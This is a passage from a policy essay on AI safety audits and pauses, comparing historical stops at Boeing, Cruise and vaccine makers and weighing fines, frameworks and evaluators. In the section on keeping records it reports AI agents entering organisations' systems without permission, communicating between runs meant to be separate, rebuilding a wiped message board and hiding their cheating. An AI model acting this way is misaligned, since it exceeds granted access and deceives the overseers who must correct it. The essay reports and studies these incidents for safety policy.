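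Waymo gained most from the stops at Uber and Cruise, and it seems to have been more careful than either company. It did recall its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, but it corrected the problem with an update and kept the service running.

### What separated the costly stops

| Stop | Who stopped it | Length | Position before | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
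| Falcon 9, 2024 | SpaceX and the FAA | 2, 13 and 15 days | Dominant | No visible change |
| Johnson & Johnson's vaccine trial, 2020 | The company | 11 days | Behind two leaders | Third to win US authorisation |
| AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial, 2020 | The company, then the FDA | 47 days | About a month behind | No US authorisation |
| Bluebird's sickle-cell therapy, 2021 | The company, then the FDA | About 4 months | Leading, but already slipping | Approved level with its rival |
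| Uber's cars, 2018 | Uber, then Arizona | 9 months | Far behind Waymo | Gave up the business in 2020 |
| Vulcan, 2026 | ULA and the Space Force | 9 months | Challenger | Six launches moved, then another failure |
| Cruise, 2023 | California, then Cruise | Nearly 14 months, with no restart | Close to Waymo | Closed as a robotaxi business |
| Space Shuttle, 1986 | NASA | 32 months | Leading, with Ariane gaining | Left the commercial market |

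Developers stopped for a year or more lost a market, and those stopped for two weeks or less did not. The length of the stop may not explain the difference, because it depends partly on what went wrong and how well the company understands its own system. SpaceX could remove an unnecessary part, while Cruise had to rebuild a regulator's trust. A weak developer is therefore more likely to have an accident, to take a long time recovering, and to lose its market even if nobody stops it. Uber was already hundreds of times worse than Waymo on the best available measure before anyone ordered it off the road.

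False alarms are a fairer test of how much lost time hurts a developer. If the illness that stops a trial turns out to be unrelated to the drug, the stop is little evidence of the developer's quality, and what follows is mostly the effect of the delay. Johnson & Johnson lost 11 days at most and AstraZeneca 47, and neither lost first place as a result. These are only two cases, and a vaccine doesn't help its maker design the next one in the way an AI model can. But they suggest that a short stop does much less damage than a real fault like the one Johnson & Johnson faced a few months later.

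Market position also mattered. A dominant company has more data for finding the fault and more customers who can't leave. Even Boeing kept most of its customers through the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX, since the only other large maker of airliners had a full order book. The Shuttle was the only leader here to lose its market entirely, and it did so only after the government decided to withdraw it. Among the challengers, Cruise suffered most because an equally capable competitor was already serving the same streets.

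OpenAI's pauses were as short as SpaceX's, but its position is more like Cruise's because it has close competitors and many customers can switch to them within days. A stop of several months would therefore be much more dangerous to OpenAI than its two pauses in 2026 were, especially if the company hid part of what had happened.

Some of the longest stops followed warnings that a shorter stop might have dealt with. NASA had seen damaged seals on earlier Shuttle flights, ULA had lost a similar nozzle in 2024, and California had made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine less than two months before the October accident. Nobody can be sure that a longer investigation at those points would have found the fault. But going without a pause of a few weeks did not always let developers continue uninterrupted, since NASA later had to stop for 32 months.

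## Judging whether the audit will be skipped

All the estimates of delay so far assume the developer carries out the audit. But a developer that fears being overtaken may skip it, which can do harm even if no rival gets ahead.

### When skipping pays

A developer that cares only about money gains by skipping an audit when

V > pF + s × q × L

V is what the avoided delay is worth to the developer. F is the fine for skipping the audit, and p is the chance that the authorities find out and make the developer pay. L is the total damage an accident would do, q is how much skipping raises the chance of one, and s is the share of the damage that the developer would bear through lawsuits, lost customers and harm to its business.

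Suppose a new model will add $5 billion a year to a company's sales. A two-week delay for an audit then costs $5 billion × 14/365, or about $192 million. A $1 million fine for skipping the audit would hardly matter, since even a company that was certain to pay it would lose only half a per cent of what it gained. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. That outweighs the $192 million if the chance of paying is above 192/1,500, or about 13 per cent.

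If skipping the audit raises the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, expected damage rises by $1 billion. That is five times what the delay costs, so society as a whole is better off with the audit. But a developer that would bear a tenth of the damage counts only $100 million of it, so it skips the audit unless the expected fine is at least $92 million. If the fine is $1.5 billion, the developer would need to face a 6 per cent chance of paying it. With no fine, the developer would have to bear more than 19 per cent of the damage for the audit to be worthwhile. No company can lose more than it is worth, so its share of the damage from the largest accidents may be tiny.

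V is also harder to estimate than the example suggests, partly because sales are not profit. If running the model uses up half of the $5 billion, the delay costs $96 million, slightly less than the developer's own share of the accident losses, so the audit is worth doing even without a fine. But V is much larger if the audit also delays research and the developer thinks it is in a race. Under Gan's formula for three equal companies, a two-week delay lowers a company's chance of winning the commercial prize by about three quarters of a percentage point. If the prize is worth $200 billion, the delay costs about $1.5 billion, as much as the whole 3 per cent fine. A large fine can therefore deter a developer from skipping an audit that only delays sales, but may not be enough if managers think the audit will decide the race.

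### Penalties in California and Europe

California's SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires such a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors and how it reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. But the law sets no standard for the audit, so a framework that promises very little testing can be legal. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

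The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists that cut among several concessions. Another concession on the list lets developers keep risk assessments of internally used models private and send the state confidential summaries instead.

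The penalty for breaking a framework also applies only to the framework that the law requires. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet that requirement, and says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary policy might therefore not have broken its legal framework. It still couldn't safely claim to have run tests it had skipped, because California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

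Europe can impose much larger fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose it since 2 August 2026. The table shows how likely a company must be to pay each fine for the expected fine to exceed the $192 million in the example, leaving out accident losses.

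| Penalty for a company with $50 billion turnover | Amount | Chance of paying at which it deters |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Too small even if certain |
| California, one violation under the earlier bill | $10 million | Too small even if certain |
| EU, a fine of 0.5 per cent of turnover | $250 million | 77% |
| EU, maximum fine | $1.5 billion | 13% |

A company might reasonably expect a warning before a fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if talks are not enough. But those powers include requiring a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission can also demand documents and commission independent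 evaluations with access to source code. If a fifth of the example company's turnover came from the European Union, each month without those sales would cost it more than $800 million. A 13 per cent chance of detection seems achievable if a model on sale has had no audit, but much less so if a rushed audit produced the right paperwork.

### How to skip without refusing

A developer can usually avoid a full audit without refusing one. It can shorten the tests, leave out some hazards, choose auditors who hope to be hired again, decide that a model falls below the threshold for an audit, or let staff start using the model before the audit. Each of these choices can also be sensible, so it is hard for outsiders to prove that a company has skipped anything.

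For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion from the severe risks it covers. OpenAI argues that this risk needs solutions across society and that its product rules already forbid political manipulation. That may be right, but the framework no longer requires a model to pass a persuasion test before release.

Classification gives a company more freedom to skip an audit. The same framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but covers internal agents only if they substantially extend what AI can do. Smaller models made from one that OpenAI has already judged not highly dangerous normally need no extra safety measures, and an internal safety group decides doubtful cases. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report and told the news site TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI did have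 more capable models at the time, but the company itself decided how to classify a model it wanted to release.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the company concludes that a model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its public mission, can also demand a review at any time. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's recent speed is about twice its historical rate, which is very close to the second threshold. If the trust hasn't asked for a review, a debatable measurement could therefore decide whether one is required. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold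 is not crossed if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors hold the overall rate steady. The company has invited outsiders in without waiting for the rule to require it.

Reviewing a model after staff have begun to use it removes most of the delay and much of the protection. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly. A company using the model for research could make a lot of progress in that time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now lists alignment tests and close monitoring as part of internal deployment, so OpenAI at least treats the start of staff use as a time for checks.

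### Friendly auditors in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provide the best evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. A court order in the 1990s required many polluting plants there to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two co-authors describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

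The researchers picked about half of the plants at random for a new system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditor's measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring and paying auditors as before and served as the comparison group.

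The old audit system produced mostly false reassurance. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a plant looked legal and the number was still plausible.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people. The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

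Because the researchers changed several things together, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the lottery, the common fund or the repeat measurements. A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that inspection alone achieves little. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues report that plants given extra inspections complied only slightly more often. The regulator learned of more violations but mostly punished the extreme ones. In the skipping condition, raising p has little effect on plants that expect F to be close to zero.

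AI auditors also depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine, and AI companies have tried to limit this conflict of interest. OpenAI has let in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under rules that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic bars external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. Such rules address the most obvious conflicts, but a reviewer who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, an engineer could expose a lenient auditor by measuring the same chimney again. A lenient AI auditor would be harder to expose, because no comparable measurement shows whether a model would act against its developer.

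### Companies that stay small to avoid an audit

Some American companies have changed their size to avoid an audit. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required outside auditors to report on listed companies' internal controls, the procedures that guard against errors and fraud in the accounts. The rule took effect in 2004 for companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands. Smaller companies received repeated postponements and, in 2010, a permanent exemption.

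Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that small companies had begun to behave as though they wanted to stay below the limit. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and released more bad news, which tends to lower a share price. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found unusually many companies just below this limit and several others. They estimated from how far companies went to stay there that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company about 4 per cent of its market value. That total covers many rules, so the controls audit accounts for only part of it.

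Companies bore costs to avoid the audit, which suggests that they expected it to be expensive and gave little weight to what it might find. The exempt companies did need checking, since the GAO reported in 2013 that they had corrected their published accounts more often than audited companies. However, small companies may keep worse accounts with or without the audit.

A leading AI developer can't realistically keep its revenue below California's $500 million limit, and splitting itself up wouldn't help because the law adds in the revenue of affiliated companies. It has more control over the size of each model. California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so dividing one training run into stages doesn't avoid the law's limit on computing power. But the definition doesn't clearly count the computing power used to train a larger model whose outputs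 the developer uses to train a smaller one. A small model trained this way could be nearly as capable as a large one and still fall below the computing-power limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the clearest case of a company checking less because a rival was ahead. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. The following summer, American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, was ready to order hundreds of them. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but that would have taken years longer, so it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

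The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward, which in some conditions made the nose tend to rise. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's involvement. Boeing also decided that pilots of older 737s should be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which airlines wanted to avoid paying for. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed that training.

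The FAA, which certifies aircraft, lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, while Boeing continues to pay and manage them. By the end of the 737 MAX project, the agency had delegated most of the certification work. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the transport committee of the House of Representatives, cites a 2016 company survey in which 39 per cent of these employees reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

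In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor. The FAA specialists who decided what training pilots needed didn't learn of the change. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the specialists. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. The specialists required no simulator training, and the pilots' manual left MCAS out.

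On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing and the FAA could then have stopped to investigate before anyone else died. That December the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots a warning and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

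Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and it didn't carry American passengers again until the end of 2020. By January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion. Its criminal fine was $244 million. When the MAX returned, pilots had to train in a simulator after all.

Boeing bore a large share of the accident losses but still wasn't careful, probably because its managers thought the extra risk (q in the skipping condition) was close to zero. A company that thinks its product is safe won't fear the cost of an accident, however large its share. Audits are most useful when a developer underestimates q, but that is also when it sees the least reason to have one.

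Competition only partly explains what Boeing did. Certification took about five years, so Boeing hardly rushed the aircraft through, and much of what it avoided was training costs rather than delay. The pressure on Boeing to lower its standards came from Airbus having a good product earlier, not from Airbus being careless.

### Shorter tests at AI companies

AI developers have faced similar accusations. In the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Criddle (2025) reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models. GPT-4's testers had about six months before its 2023 release, and one said some dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

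Efficiency could explain some of the change, because a company can run thousands of automated tests overnight, but it can't explain all of it if people need weeks of experimenting to discover what a model can do. The Preparedness Framework itself treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It also provides for "deep dives" by human experts, but doesn't require them for any model that passes the automated tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that the framework appeared shortly after the reports of shorter testing and added a new kind of published report on how well safeguards work.

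Such claims are hard to judge from outside, as an earlier dispute shows. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. Yet miclchen estimates that outside testers had access to versions of the model for about two and a half months. Both can be true, because early access doesn't guarantee long testing of the final model. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

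### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies account for the risk of being overtaken. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards in an area if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

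The conditions are stricter than critics sometimes imply, because the clause applies to the protection around a model and doesn't excuse OpenAI from testing it. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and the requirement to stay above the rival's level of protection demands little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The test of overall risk also has a gap. Once one dangerous system is available, each additional one adds less danger than the last, so several companies could each pass the test in turn while protection across the industry fell.

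Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contains a looser version of the same idea, warning that Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's retreat went further because its original promise was firmer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The February 2026 version dropped this requirement. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that a company spokesperson cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

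Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too when it announced the new policy. It had found that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results gave them little reason to. It also expected to need some protection that no single company could provide. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

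These are serious problems with the old promise, and Anthropic could have avoided them less openly by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is also a reason to examine it for longer. If a company gave up its pause whenever the evidence was unclear, it would rarely pause, because the evidence is usually unclear at first.

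Anthropic's new policy makes it harder for the company to use rivals as an excuse in private. If it decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because others are doing the same, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision.

### What happened when the promises came due

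OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development of a model with critical cyber capabilities, and in August 2026 it did hold back work on Astra when it couldn't rule them out. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, so its next decision may fall under different rules.

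Anthropic, which had made the weaker promise, continued in August but postponed a major training run three months later, although no incident had forced it to. Written commitments therefore poorly predicted which company would stop, or when.

Both companies stopped while they were at or near the front, and they lost something by doing so. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as real, and that its leaders want common safety standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The pauses are evidence against the simplest prediction, that a company in a close race will always skip the check. They are weaker evidence about checks that the public never hears of. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed serious incidents, and carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend.

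### Reputation, customers and recruitment

Skipping an audit can damage a developer's reputation as well as expose it to fines. Amodei argues that companies compete to look responsible, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited were attracted by a particular safety practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in it. He sees a similar effect, though less often, among customers and in the media.

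Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures. But skilled researchers are scarce, and some have moved for such reasons. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. The employees who petitioned for a slowdown in 2026 also showed managers that they could lose staff by cutting checks. Employees are harder to deceive than outsiders because they can often see whether a test took place. Anthropic gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, although until July 2026 it promised the reports to all staff with ordinary clearance.

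Customers have mixed incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice, so each agency will pay to make it safer. Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others.

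The supplier may still spend too little on safety. It earns money from safety only through the fees it negotiates with customers, who keep part of the benefit. If an improvement saved them $100 million and the supplier could collect half of that in higher fees, it would have no commercial reason to spend more than $50 million on it. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a very strict one lowers profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes, where most of the victims would not be customers.

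Businesses can also notice a rude or unreliable chatbot, but they can't see whether the developer examined what its agents did during training. Some customers may prefer less checking. The airlines that bought the 737 MAX wanted to save on pilot training, and an AI company's customers may want a better model two weeks sooner more than they want an audit that mostly benefits other people.

Investors can also push in either direction. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, while another found the warnings credible. A reputation for safety matters most to a company that has built its business on it. A developer that competes mainly on price or speed has much less of that reputation to lose, so the incentive to protect it is weakest for the less careful developers that critics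 of audits worry about.

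## Designing audits that cost less lead

A company has less reason to skip a shorter audit. It can save some time on its own through how it keeps records, chooses what to stop, and plans the restart. Other savings depend on rules that also slow its rivals.

### What one company can do

An investigation goes faster if the evidence already exists. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests on its own models. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic could check these old tests because it had kept the transcripts, and searching them doesn't require a pause in training.

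Records help only if someone understands them. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to record decisions as well as data. Before an important decision takes effect, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. If OpenAI had required someone to sign off on continuing after the May traffic, it might have examined the traffic more closely. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, so a company needs to keep its logs where its models can't change them.

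Stopping only the affected work can save much more time. Suppose an incident involves a third of the computing power that a company uses for capability research. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the other two thirds still give 82 per cent of the usual speed. A 20-day stop then sets the company's research back by less than four days. The saving is smaller if the stopped third includes the training run for the next model, because that model may still arrive 20 days late.

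The danger is that the fault extends further than the company thinks. OpenAI's agents communicated between runs that the company had meant to keep separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service they had used and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A company can reduce this risk by stopping a wide range of work at first, then resuming each piece once investigators have cleared it, as OpenAI did after the attack. This delays more work in the first few days, when the company knows least about what went wrong.

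Examiners can also work while development continues. If a six-week examination begins four weeks before training ends, it adds only two weeks to the schedule. But the developer will change the model during those four weeks, so the examiners have to repeat their most important tests on the final version. Working in parallel suits routine checks better than forensic pauses. If a model has already escaped its test environment, it could escape again if left running during the investigation.

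A company can save more time by deciding in advance what it must show before it resumes work after a pause. Stock exchanges similarly set in advance the price fall at which trading will stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues favor this example because people write the rule while they are calm. An AI company could list the evidence it needs, name the person who decides, and set a date for the decision. It would spend less time arguing after an accident, and its managers would find it harder to lower the standard in response to a rival's release. Medical device approvals were much faster once the FDA had published guidelines for that type of device.

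The list may not fit a new kind of failure, so someone still needs the power to extend the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to test that power under independent observation, or admit that they have never tested it. They would have each company publish how long it takes to build a model and to check one. None of this requires a company to slow down or reveal what its models can do, so the first company to adopt it should lose little of its lead.

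### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders who arrive after an accident first have to learn how the company works. This is why FAA officials thought their own investigations of rocket failures would take 10 to 20 times as long as the companies' investigations. An embedded evaluator learns this before an accident happens. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.

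Anthropic began giving a team from METR this kind of access in October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has let in four organisations, including METR.

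METR's next report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how a company can protect its lead during such an audit, and what the public loses as a result. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk. But to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on them.

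The lack of a veto therefore offers real but limited protection. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Readers can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation. A second evaluator with the same access could check it without giving rivals anything to copy.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because governments force them to. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job at the company. He thinks the result will resemble Arthur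 Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Instead, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a government agency could assign evaluators by lottery, similar to the system that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. This would be only a partial solution because evaluators could still take jobs at the companies later, though a long cooling-off period would help.

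Evaluators also can't order a company to stop. They can ask questions, warn the board and publish. This limit matters more when managers have already ruled out a delay than when the company wants to find its own faults. Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, and Lifland supports that part of his plan. Such a law would also protect a careful company's lead, because its rivals would have to spend time on evaluators too.

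### Three ways to slow every developer

Amodei also proposes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees with most of this as well. His larger disagreements with Amodei are about whether to pause and whether safety depends on a deal with China, but they also disagree about which rule should limit the speed of development.

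The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, has described several possible rules with example numbers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan sets out what an inspector would have to observe to enforce each rule.

| Rule | Example | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 60–90 days in Amodei's plan, nine months in the AI Futures Project's example | Which model capability researchers are using |
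| Cap on computing for capability research | At least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company classifies its computing |
| Limit tied to safety cases | At most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

A waiting period is the easiest of these rules for one company to try, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Inspectors mostly need to know which models the researchers can access, and they should be able to find that in the company's own logs. The hardest part is deciding which models the rule covers. Amodei's version would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release many small improvements and argue that none was significant.

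The wording of an audit rule also affects which companies it slows. A rule that covers only models that advance the frontier would reduce the lead of whichever company is ahead, because it would slow that company but not a rival a few weeks behind, whose new model only matches what already exists. Covering every model above a fixed level of capability would avoid this.

Häggström finds Anthropic's 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow down to about 50, but after reading the new plan he thinks 85 is closer. Häggström, who supports a campaign called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should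 delay that outcome whatever anyone else does.

His argument implies that the danger from Anthropic's own models matters more than whether rivals overtake it, but it doesn't show that they would fail to overtake. This is reasonable if a rival's systems would be about as dangerous as Anthropic's, since stopping would then at least gain some time. The argument is much weaker if the rival would take far fewer precautions. Lifland also wants to wait longer than 60 to 90 days, but he considers the 14-day experiment useful, partly because it gives a company practice.

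Caps on computing cause a more predictable delay. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies could use at most 5 per cent of their computing power for capability research. If a company would otherwise use half its computing power and take 18 months to reach top-expert-dominating AI, Gan's arrival-time formula gives a delay of about 15 months. This delay is longer than China's estimated catch-up time, but the catch-up estimate assumes a complete halt. In Gan's scenario of a foreign follower, a leader that uses more than 0.86 per cent of its computing power for capability research stays ahead, although at 5 per cent its lead would shrink considerably.

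A cap's weakness is that companies classify their own work. Research that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful, and a company would have a strong incentive to call it safety research. The AI Futures Project's example reduces this problem by counting only published safety research. Outsiders can then check the work, and rivals can use it to make their own models safer.

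A limit tied to safety cases directly targets the danger. It is also the only one of these rules that should delay a less careful developer more than a careful one, because a company that had already done the work to show that its model was safe could continue while others waited. That makes it the most attractive rule for anyone worried about careless developers, provided that assessors can tell which companies have done that work.

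Auditors may not be able to judge whether a model is too dangerous. Nobody knows how to measure a 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has already found that it often can't tell from its tests whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science. His group therefore prefers to cap computing power for now, though he still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models because he trusts companies' judgement of their own products even less. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project guessed that a safety-case system would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent, which is still a very large risk.

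### Limiting both danger and delay

Policymakers want to promise that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development won't be delayed so long that a rival overtakes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when they can keep both promises. That depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

Gan's example starts from an 18-month takeoff and allows 12 months of delay, so development may take up to 30 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If it put all of its computing power into safety research, each halving would take just under three months, so complying would take at least 17.2 months.

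That fits within 30 months, but only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30). Below that, the company would have to exceed the risk ceiling or miss the deadline, whatever schedule it chose. A government that promised both limits before it knew how productive safety research was might have to break one of those promises.

The paper also gives a schedule close to the best possible one. The company first puts all of its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path some months late. This works because its computing capacity keeps growing during the delay. If capacity doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late has four times as much as it would have had at the same stage of the original path. It can therefore reach every level of capability exactly 12 months late using 12.5 per cent of its capacity instead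 of 50, and use the rest for safety research.

This schedule meets both promises if safety research is at least about 21 per cent more productive than the minimum any schedule needs. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. However, customers get no computing power for the first two years, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the beginning, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

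No private company could survive two years without serving customers unless someone else paid its bills, so the first version shows what is possible rather than what a company might do. The rival is also only a fixed deadline in this model, so 12 months might be too long if the rival sped up during the safety work.

The timing is also disputed. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, early safety research may be less productive than Gan assumes, and a later pause could achieve more in the same time. But a later pause can't undo the risks a company took before it.

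The paper also helps in choosing between capping computing and requiring safety cases. A cap fixes the dates but not the danger, whereas safety cases limit the danger, at least on paper, but leave the length of the delay open. People who most fear that China will overtake should therefore prefer the cap, and those who mainly fear losing control of American models should prefer safety cases.

### The White House Accord

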